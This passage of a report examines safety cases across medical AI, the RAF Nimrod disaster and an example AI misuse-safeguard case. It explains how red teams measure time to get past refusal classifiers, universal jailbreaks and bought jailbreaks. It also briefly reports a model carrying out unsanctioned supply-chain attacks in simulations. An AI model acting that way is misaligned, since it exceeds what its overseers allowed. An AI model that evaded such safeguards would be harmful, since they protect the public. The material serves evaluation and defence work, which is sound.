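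Before approval, the committee wanted trials that included patients like those in ordinary practice and measured daily functioning as well as symptoms. It considered waiting lists a poor comparison. It also asked for the false-negative rate for safety events, the share of dangerous situations that the app fails to recognise. Testing would start under close supervision by clinicians and proceed in steps. After approval, the manufacturer would watch for drift, overuse, harm and gradual expansion of what people used the app for.

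Therabot, a chatbot from Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth, produced strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. A classifier looked for signs of crisis, but staff also reviewed all the messages in near real time and intervened when necessary. The trial therefore tested the chatbot with staff oversight, just as the aficamten trial tested the drug with regular heart scans. The Therabot trial can't show how safe the chatbot would be for patients whose messages nobody reads.

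Speakers disagreed about who should check a device that keeps changing. Jacobson wanted developers to test their own systems continually while the FDA audited the process. Researchers from MIT wanted independent scientists to have direct access to the models to simulate crises. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the FDA should examine drift before approval because it too often approves products first and deals with problems later. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, doubted that anyone could properly evaluate a constantly changing system, especially with the FDA's limited staff. Independent access looks particularly useful because it doesn't rely on developers to look for their own failures, and simulated patients don't expose anyone's private conversations.

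The FDA then asked how the answers would change if the manufacturer widened the app's use. In the first scenario, people with a diagnosis could get it without a prescription. In the second, the app would also diagnose depression, and in the third it would diagnose and treat several conditions. The committee judged all three much riskier than the prescription app. It would consider the first only for mild depression, with strong evidence that the app worked as well as it did under supervision. It also wanted much stronger evidence for patients aged 21 and under, and was very uncomfortable with them using the app without a clinician.

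### How false alarms depend on who uses the detector

Moving to over-the-counter sale could change the crisis detector's results even if its software stayed the same. Suppose it catches 90% of users in crisis (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 99% of the others (its specificity). Suppose also that 1 in 100 people with a prescription is in crisis in a given week, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the wider group who buy the app over the counter.

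The share of alarms that are correct is:

```
correct alarms ÷ all alarms = p × 0.90 ÷ (p × 0.90 + (1 − p) × 0.01)

where p is the share of users in crisis
```

For 100,000 users in each setting, the weekly results would be:

| | Prescription only | Over the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | 1,000 | 100 |
| Crises detected | 900 | 90 |
| Crises missed | 100 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| False alarms | 990 | 999 |
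| Share of alarms that are correct | 48% | 8% |

The detector misses the same percentage of crises in both settings and raises almost the same number of false alarms. But staff who answer the alarms would find a person in crisis about half the time in the first setting and one time in twelve in the second. To reach about half in the second setting, the manufacturer would have to raise specificity from 99% to 99.9%.

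The low share of correct alarms can then lead staff to miss more crises. Suppose staff act on 95% of correct alarms when about half of all alarms are correct, but on only 60% when nearly all are false. The detector still misses 10% of crises in both settings, but the share of people in crisis who get no help rises from 14.5% in the first to 46% in the second. That share is the residual risk that matters to patients, and a test of the software alone would not reveal it.

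The calculation also assumes that sensitivity stays at 90%, but sensitivity might fall if over-the-counter users describe their problems differently or if some hide a crisis to avoid intervention. The manufacturer would have to test sensitivity in this new group.

A residual-risk statement that gave only "90% sensitivity and 99% specificity" would leave all this out. A better statement would include the setting, the expected numbers and the assumptions about staff, and would specify when the manufacturer must revise it:

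```
Use covered      Adults with a prescription; about 1 in 100 in crisis each week
Missed crises    10% (likely range 7% to 15%; detector caught 180 of 200 in tests)
                 About 100 a week per 100,000 users
False alarms     1% of users not in crisis
                 About 990 a week per 100,000 users
Correct alarms   48% of all alarms
                 31% if 1 user in 200 is in crisis; 8% if 1 in 1,000
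Staff response   Assumes that staff act on 95% of correct alarms
Revise if        Correct alarms fall below 30%, staff response falls below 90%,
                 the software changes, or a new group of users gets access
```

False alarms matter even more for the AI assistant's blocking classifier, because dangerous requests are probably much rarer than mental-health crises. If 1 request in 100,000 were dangerous, a classifier with the same accuracy would stop about 1,100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it caught. The developer would be under pressure to make it less strict, which would let more dangerous requests through. A safety case should therefore give the classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic alongside its red-team results.

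### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's next major step after the meeting was to publish a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The paper does not propose or change any policy, and comments are due by 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to issue the main guidance, so formal rules for generative AI may also be a long way off. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

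The paper suggests judging risk by how much the software does on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An app that gives a patient a risk score would rank lower on autonomy than one that prescribes medication. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a conversation can move between these levels, because a chatbot may begin by giving information and end by telling the patient what to do. The FDA is therefore considering tests that follow whole conversations.

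Nobody can test every message a patient might type. The FDA's alternative is to assess the software somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The manufacturer would first test the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication outside the clinic, then confirm that it works under realistic conditions. The second stage could range from running the device on old patient records to a randomised trial. The comparison is limited because, unlike a newly qualified doctor, the device can change overnight if a supplier replaces its underlying model.

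This can happen to a device that uses another company's model. The manufacturer remains responsible for the finished device, but a change control plan is little use if the manufacturer learns of a change only after it has happened. The FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would help manufacturers notice and respond to their suppliers' updates. Model developers could also voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA, and device manufacturers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission.

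The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for strong monitoring afterwards. For the crisis detector, this would work much better for false alarms than for missed crises. Staff discover a false alarm when they respond to it, so the manufacturer could measure the rate within weeks. A missed crisis produces no alarm. If reviewers read the messages of random users who had set off no alarm that week, they would expect to find about one missed crisis per 1,000 users in the prescription setting and about one per 10,000 over the counter. Emergency records might reveal some other missed crises, but only after the patient had come to harm. The manufacturer therefore needs good evidence about missed crises before the detector goes on sale, including tests with simulated patients, and should repeat those tests after every update.

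## The RAF Nimrod: a safety case that left its hazards open

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod MR2, a maritime patrol aircraft, was wrong when officials accepted it. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, later a judge, investigated the background to the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His findings are relevant to the dispute over AI safety cases, because some critics think that a document written to show that a system is safe will mislead the people who write it.

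### How the aircraft caught fire

Nimrod XV230 had refuelled in mid-air during a routine mission over Helmand Province. The fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment.

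The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, leaves no doubt that a duct carrying very hot air ignited fuel in a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking pipe coupling as the next most likely source. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The fuel's exact route may never be known, but in every explanation Haddon-Cave considered viable, the fuel reached the same hot duct.

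If the fuel came from an overflow, no part of the aircraft had broken. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains that a valve in front of the bay released fuel by design, and that the fuel could run back along the fuselage and seep into the bay through joints. The hot duct was also working normally. The danger came from the combination of three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Every part could have passed its own tests without revealing the hazard. Finding it required considering the whole aircraft, which was the purpose of the safety case.

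### How the safety case came to be accepted

In September 2002, new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

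BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. Some hazards were both, including H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems only vaguely recommended further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately withheld how many hazards it had left open. In his later speech, he said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team had delegated the work to a fairly junior person and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting without an adequate briefing, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

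The project team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself. It rated H73 "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave called plainly wrong. Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The file therefore appeared to show progress, although nobody had properly assessed the hazard, and a later reader could not tell from the rating how little work had gone into it.

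The safety case also contained factual errors about the aircraft. The table lists each claim that the Military Aviation Authority criticises, what was true, and who could have corrected the claim.

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area. | The area had neither. | Anyone who inspected it |
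| The duct carried hot air only while the engines were starting. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for air conditioning. | Aircrew |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places. Some ducting had none. | Maintenance crews |
| A leak from a fuel coupling would happen once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006. | Anyone who checked the maintenance records |

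The rate in the last claim was far too low. Taken literally, one leak per million flying hours would produce a leak every fortnight only if the fleet flew 26 million hours a year, which would take about 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night.

Very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the safety case existed, so most staff there could not correct it. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologised for them.

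### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a record of what they already knew. But the flying record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half of those years and the RAF had flown the aircraft much harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, the air-conditioning duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

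Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases encourage this kind of mistake. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe and discount the rest. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, under the subject line *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that this bias affects reviewers as well as authors. She thought most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and she doubted that regulators could have the expertise to judge a new argument for every system. She preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience. In another message, she added that a required process avoids confirmation bias because a company that follows it does not choose which evidence to submit.

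To see how much this choice can matter, suppose that an unsafe system passes each of a series of independent tests half the time. It would pass ten out of ten only about once in 1,000 attempts, so a report of ten passes looks convincing. But it would pass at least ten out of 20 tests 59% of the time, so a developer that ran 20 tests and reported only ten passes could often produce the same report. The developer need not be dishonest, since it may sincerely believe that the failed tests were badly designed and be more willing to believe this of failures than of passes.

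A safety case can avoid this problem if its author lists the tests in advance and reports every result, but the pressure to reach a favourable conclusion is harder to remove. Haddon-Cave saw it in military safety cases generally, which he described as self-fulfilling prophecies because they argued that equipment was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. He extended the warning to Goal Structuring Notation, a method whose weakness is that even a careful author starts from a top-level claim of safety and then looks for support.

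Confirmation bias explains only part of what happened to the Nimrod. BAE Systems' reports contained the unfavourable evidence, but it was in hundreds of pages that nobody at QinetiQ read.

Required processes did not prevent it either. The project team broke its own safety management plan, and QinetiQ's sign-off breached the relevant regulations and standards. A specific rule might have helped, such as a ban on fuel and hot ducts sharing a compartment without fire suppression. But somebody would have had to check the compartment itself, because the safety case wrongly recorded that it had fire suppression.

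In arguing against safety cases, Leveson also states that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who quotes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls it a bold statement. The comparison alone is weak evidence against safety cases, because governments have often introduced them after disasters in dangerous industries, which might have had more accidents under any rules.

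The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. Much of her criticism would not apply to a document that also explains why the system might be unsafe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases because those objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible and deserves attention.

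### Recorded doubts, independent review and a current document

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. He wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and backed by a single risk register, and he wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to have a major role in writing them.

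Recording doubts would help guard against confirmation bias, but the Nimrod's safety case shows that a record is not enough. BAE Systems recorded hazards as open, and the process continued anyway. An open hazard must change what happens next. For example, the ministry could have refused any safety case that gave no rating to a hazard that could destroy the aircraft. The developer of the AI assistant could similarly list every unresolved weakness on the first page, with the name of the person who accepted it and the reason.

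Independent reviewers need the skill and authority to object. Haddon-Cave quoted a former railway inspector who complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. QinetiQ was formally independent, but Haddon-Cave described its approach as lax and compliant. A reviewer of the assistant's safety case should therefore be able to run new tests and delay the release, and should have to report which documents they read.

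The third defence is to keep the document current. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. If maintenance crews had been able to add each fuel leak to it, the estimate of one in a million hours would soon have been abandoned.

In December 2009 the ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009). Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered renaming safety cases "risk cases" but rejected the change, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses the term "safety case". The authority made bad safety cases easier to challenge, but according to its manual, safety cases are still too often just stores of evidence with no clear argument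 connecting it to the claim of safety.

### Safety cases for finished AI models

Feakins and colleagues accept that AI researchers test models rigorously and do not set out to write rubber-stamp documents. But they think that using safety cases to justify finished models, instead of to guide their development, risks what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", in which paperwork replaces real safety. They list the UK AI Security Institute's example safety case for misuse safeguards among the works that cover development only briefly or not at all. They also note that none of the AI safety-case work they list had been formally peer reviewed.

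Under this proposal, the safety case would begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. For the assistant, the developer would first consider removing dangerous scientific material from the training data. It can't remove everything, so it would record what remains and train the model to refuse certain requests. Refusal training is imperfect too, so the developer would record that weakness and add another safeguard. A named risk owner would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, along with any side effects of the safeguards. A hazard log would track each hazard and who must act on it.

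The Nimrod's record partly supports this criticism. The safety case was written more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, when the design was long settled. But Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work between 2001 and 2005 would have found the fire hazard and prevented the accident. A late safety case can therefore still save lives, and being late was not this one's decisive fault.

Late discovery does make problems harder to fix. The safety researcher Tim Kelly, whose article both Haddon-Cave and the Military Aviation Authority recommend, describes the "apologetic safety case". Its author discovers a problem after the design is final, when a redesign would be unacceptable, and looks for reasons why it doesn't matter. How strongly an AI developer faces this temptation depends on what would have to change. It can replace a blocking classifier shortly before release, but removing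 something the model should never have learned may mean repeating months of work. The criticism by Feakins and colleagues therefore applies more to decisions about training than to safeguards added afterwards. It is also a criticism of how AI developers use safety cases, since the method already allows them to start early.

### Whether writing the case distorts the developer's reasoning

Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, author of the 2025 post *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. They say he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they worsen developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism resembles their own.

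This reply answers only part of the objection. A developer can collect evidence from the first day and still interpret it in favour of release, especially if the developer expects to earn money from the model. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" would have been just as harmful in a safety case started in 1969. An AI developer could similarly believe that a new model is safe because the previous one caused no known harm, even though the new model can do more.

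A risk report would reduce this pressure because its author does not have to conclude that the system is safe, and can instead write that the risk is high or unknown. But the Nimrod documents suggest a limit to this solution. BAE Systems concealed the open hazards because they showed that its work was incomplete, and a risk report can be incomplete too. Its readers can also ignore it. Someone must still decide whether to release the model, and the temptation to read the evidence favourably will affect that decision instead.

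Developers could ask one team to argue for release and another to argue against it, and give both arguments to the person who decides. This would use each team's bias to expose weak points in the other's argument. It would work only if the second team had equal access to the model and its test results, and examined them closely. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ asked no intelligent questions at the Nimrod handover meetings.

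In one respect, confirmation bias is more dangerous for AI safeguards than it was for the Nimrod. Attackers search for whatever an AI safety case's author overlooked, whereas fuel reaches a hot duct only by accident.

### Where the system ends

A safety case, by definition, covers a system in a stated setting, but it is hard to define either one precisely for a highly capable AI model. The system might include only the model and its classifier, or also the tools the model can use and the software that customers build around it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) points to the open settings in which developers are rapidly releasing frontier models, and to new hazardous behaviour that the models' capabilities may produce. It treats these as problems for a broader safety case that covers the technology and the people and organisations around it.

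The Military Aviation Authority explains that manufacturers, maintenance companies and airlines can each make a separate safety argument because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting. Military aircraft do more varied and dangerous work, so the authority wants the operator to own a single safety case that covers everything. AI developers resemble commercial aircraft manufacturers, but their customers' uses vary at least as much as military missions do. If the developer argues only about the model and each customer argues only about its own software, both may miss a hazard that arises from the combination.

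The Nimrod safety case made a similar mistake with a much simpler system. It missed the danger of a fuel valve just in front of a compartment with a hot duct, and it misdescribed when crews used the duct. Both were faults of execution, because inspecting the aircraft and asking the crews could have prevented them. The assistant's developer can't ask anyone about uses that its customers have not yet invented, so better execution would solve only part of the problem.

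The developer can still narrow the claim to conditions it controls. A safety case for the assistant could cover text conversations through the developer's own website and exclude use with laboratory equipment. If a customer connected the assistant to such equipment, the developer would have to block the connection or write a new case, even if nothing had gone wrong. Narrowing the claim becomes less practical as the model becomes more capable, because customers will want to use it in more settings than the developer can examine one by one.

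## The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case for misuse safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of residual risk. It covers only one kind of attacker, an inexperienced person working alone, and one route to large-scale harm. The developer is hypothetical and the numbers are illustrative, so the paper offers a method but no evidence that any real assistant is safe.

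The method is meant to help a developer who knows that its testers needed 50 hours to get past a classifier but doesn't know whether 50 hours is enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute says it wants thresholds for such results so that developers can base release decisions on them.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

Clymer and colleagues follow a procedure from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. The table shows how they apply it.

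| Step | What the institute recommends | What the hypothetical developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | Turn policies into requirements, and name the attackers and assumptions. | Sets a limit on the harm that novices could cause along one route with the assistant's help |
| 2. Plan the safeguards | List the safeguards of each kind: system, access and maintenance. | Trains the model to refuse, screens requests and replies with classifiers, checks identities, bans accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks and repairs weaknesses daily |
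| 3. Gather evidence | Test the safeguards, and have outsiders run or check the tests. | Runs a red-team test and a separate test of account bans |
| 4. Plan regular reassessment | Test again as new jailbreaks appear. | Keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is in use |
| 5. Decide whether this is enough | Write a justification, let outsiders criticise it and consider publishing a redacted version. | Writes the safety case |

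System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful output. Access safeguards keep attackers from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working over time. The institute's principles don't cover model theft, which a complete safety case would have to address separately.

### The claims from C0 to C3

The hypothetical assistant could give an attacker real help if it had no safeguards, so the developer can't use an inability argument. It has to show that the safeguards bring the risk down to what a less capable model would pose without any. The argument, in shortened form, is:

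```
C0  With its safeguards, the assistant adds no more than T of expected harm.
  C1  It could exceed T only by helping novices along pathway Y.
  C2  While safeguards and policies are in place, the risk from
      pathway Y stays below T.
    C2.1  The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.
    C2.2  The tests do not understate the risk, now or a month ahead.
      C2.2.1  The main red-team test is cautious:
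              - its requests represent what attackers would ask for
              - its safeguards are no stronger than those in actual use
              - its testers are more skilled than novices, and have at
                least as many resources and good reason to try hard
              - the model behaves in the test as it does in use
      C2.2.2  The estimate of the time that bans cost attackers is cautious.
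      C2.2.3  The uplift model does not understate the current risk.
      C2.2.4  It also bounds the risk over the next month or more
              if the safeguards suddenly stop working.
    C2.3  The estimated risk for the coming month is below T.
  C3  The safeguards stay in place and effective throughout the deployment.
```

T could be a number of deaths per year or a sum of money. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues don't name pathway Y, though some of their evidence refers to people developing pathogens.

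Much of the tree depends on expert judgement. It is the only evidence listed for the choice of requests and for both claims about the uplift model (C2.2.3 and C2.2.4). A reviewer would need to know who the experts were, what they disagreed about, and whether they gave their estimates before seeing the red team's results.

C2.1 and C3 rest mainly on the developer's own policies, which amount to a promise. Drug companies' record on their promises to the FDA is a reason to doubt a developer's promise to repair safeguards within a month. Clymer and colleagues suggest in a footnote that developers practise their response before release. The results of a timed drill would be much better evidence for C2.1 than the policy.

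The safety case's evidence that the model behaves normally in tests includes the claim that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm by itself. That claim was more plausible for a chat assistant in 2025 than for the agents that followed. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or suppliers that the victims rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A safety case for such an agent would need another branch for harm the model causes without an attacker asking for it.

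### Measuring the time it takes to evade the safeguards

For the main test, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of pathway Y. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but must then show that the safeguards treat both alike. The people who build the safeguards don't see the requests, because they might otherwise tailor the safeguards to the test instead of to real attackers.

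The testers then try to get answers from the guarded assistant. They may choose the easiest requests, change the wording, and combine parts of different replies. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the one the assistant would give without safeguards.

The result is a curve for each tester that plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. The shape of the curve matters as much as its end point. One tester might fulfil no requests for 60 hours and then ten in the next five hours, because they have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on all of them. Another might need about six hours for every request. Both would fulfil ten requests in about the same time, but the first tester could pass the jailbreak on to anyone.

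The test is only useful if the testers try hard. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and replace those who do much worse than the others. They would also run a public bounty programme that pays only for requests the assistant fulfils. Anthropic has run similar programmes. Testers should not own shares in the developer, because shareholders would gain from the assistant's release. Testers can use whatever a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

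The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept getting banned would spend most of their time opening new accounts rather than looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, then adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A second red team measures this time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. If a new account takes three days and a tester would have lost five accounts, the developer adds 15 days to that tester's time. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods, such as identity theft, which only attackers can use.

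In actual use, the developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. This is hard to reproduce in a test, because a tester with a working jailbreak could get answers to every request before the next retraining, whereas a real attacker would stop to act on the answers. During the test, the developer therefore retrains the system every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Experts in the example judge that a novice could not benefit from more than three answers a day. If they are wrong, the test fixes weaknesses sooner than the real system would and overstates the protection.

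### From evasion time to risk

The uplift model converts evasion time into expected harm. In Clymer and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, it is:

```
risk   = a × D × average chance of success
       = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

uplift = risk with the guarded assistant − risk with no assistant

a      attempts per year
D      average damage per successful attempt
f(t)   distribution of the time t that attackers spend on an attempt
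p(t)   chance of success for an attempt of length t
```

Only p(t) differs between the scenarios. Experts estimate one curve for a world without the assistant and, with the help of capability tests, another for the assistant with no safeguards. The developer then derives the curve for the guarded assistant by adding the evasion time:

```
p_guarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unguarded( r/Q )

r      number of requests the attacker gets answered
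Q      requests per week that an attacker makes when there are no safeguards
E(r)   weeks spent evading safeguards to get r answers
```

Suppose an attacker would make 30 requests in ten weeks if the assistant had no safeguards, and evading the safeguards 30 times would add six weeks. A 16-week attempt with safeguards in place would then have the same chance of success as a ten-week attempt without them.

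Equation 2 in the paper, which gives the risk with no assistant, has a misprint: it uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant. It should clearly use the curve for no assistant, which is defined just before the equation. Anyone who copies the formula as printed would subtract the unguarded risk and get a negative uplift for almost any safeguard, making the assistant seem to reduce harm.

An invented example shows how the corrected model works. Novices make ten attempts a year. Five last 4 weeks and five last 20 weeks.

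| Scenario | Chance of success, 4 weeks | Chance of success, 20 weeks | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.05 | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Assistant with safeguards, after a universal jailbreak spreads | 1% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The third row follows from the evasion time. Suppose an attacker needs three weeks to get a first useful answer and another five weeks of evasion to get the rest. A 4-week attempt includes only one week of progress, too little to succeed. A 20-week attempt includes 12 weeks of progress, so it has the same 3% chance of success as a 12-week attempt without safeguards.

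The safeguards cut the assistant's contribution from one extra success every four years to one every ten. If someone shares a universal jailbreak that anyone can use, evading the safeguards takes almost no time and they lose their whole benefit. The estimated residual risk of 0.10 extra successes per year therefore applies only while no such jailbreak is circulating.

The formula can also overstate a safeguard's benefit. If evasion took 18 of the 20 weeks, the guarded chance of success would fall to about zero, below the 1% chance without the assistant. The uplift would be −0.05, implying that releasing the assistant made the public safer. That could be true if attackers kept wasting time on the assistant, but a sensible attacker would give up on it and use a textbook. A cautious developer should therefore keep the guarded curve at or above the curve for no assistant.

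### How far the answer depends on guesses

To reach a decision, the developer also needs D and T. Suppose that each success would kill 100 people on average and that the developer sets T at 15 expected deaths a year. The guarded assistant adds 10, so the developer can release it. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Extra deaths expected per year (limit 15) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Evasion takes 4 weeks of a long attempt instead of 8, so its chance of success is 4% | 15 |
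| Each success kills 200 people | 20 |
| The assistant's release increases attempts from 10 to 20 a year | 25 |

The red team measures only the evasion time. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the success curves, and nobody has observed enough attempts of this kind to check those estimates. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution when a safety case is very sensitive to the model's details. They still think an uncertain model is usually better than none. The estimate in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it shows which inputs the decision depends on.

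They also acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, and argue that the developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. This is hard to do for the assumption in the last row of the table, that the number of attempts is fixed, because the equations use the same number with and without the assistant. Doubling it in both cases gives 20 extra deaths, but if only the assistant's release brings in new attackers, the result is 25. The model also assumes that the assistant helps attackers only by changing how much they can achieve in a given time, which leaves out any effect on how much money they need or how confident they feel.

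If a developer cautiously doubles each of five inputs that multiply together, the estimate becomes 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. A developer whose estimate comes out slightly above T will also be tempted to look for an input it can reasonably lower, and with five cautious inputs it will probably find one. This is the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about, and the best protection is to settle the inputs before the red team reports its results.

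### When the safeguards fail suddenly

Many more people can attack the assistant after its release, so the developer has to prepare for a failure that its red team didn't find. Clymer and colleagues simulate such a failure. Novices start attempts at random times, and on a chosen date a universal jailbreak makes the guarded assistant as helpful as the unguarded one. The risk rises gradually because a novice who gets full help still has weeks or months of work to do. With the paper's example settings, the risk crosses T three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to respond within one month, restricting access to the assistant if necessary, so it should act in time.

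But the month begins when the developer identifies the problem, so it has to notice the jailbreak within the first two months to finish within three. It might see a jailbreak on a public forum within a day, but a small group could keep one secret for much longer. The hypothetical developer therefore pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they are cheap enough for a novice to afford.

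The three months also depend on how long attempts take. In the invented example, people making 4-week attempts have no chance of success while the safeguards work. Four weeks after a jailbreak spreads, people finishing 4-week attempts have had full help throughout and have a 1% chance. This alone raises the uplift from 0.10 to 0.15, the limit of 15 deaths a year, and longer attempts already under way raise it further. A response that took a month would therefore come slightly too late.

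A slightly late repair would not be a disaster. An extra month at an uplift of 0.25 instead of 0.10 adds about 0.0125 expected successes, or roughly one expected death. A developer would give a clearer picture by reporting both the yearly rate and the total harm expected before the repair, rather than only whether it had crossed the limit.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. This is doubtful because news of a working jailbreak could encourage people who had given up or never tried, just as a published method could have encouraged attacks on the Symbiq pump.

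The approach is much weaker against harms that happen quickly. If an attacker with a jailbreak could do serious damage in a few days, a one-month response would be useless, and so would most faster responses. Clymer and colleagues leave this as an open question.

They also say that the argument is difficult to make when an attacker needs only a few answers. In the invented example, most of the protection against long attempts comes from the attacker having to evade the safeguards repeatedly, as the safeguards are repaired and accounts are banned. If one answer were enough, only the time to the first success would matter, and a ban afterwards would come too late. The method therefore suits slow projects such as laboratory work better than some cyberattacks.

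### How much AI helps novices in a laboratory

The difference between the two success curves, with and without an unguarded assistant, determines how much risk safeguards can reduce. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best public evidence on this difference. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers running, so the trial compares something close to an unguarded assistant with no assistant.

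The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, and nobody taught them the techniques. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

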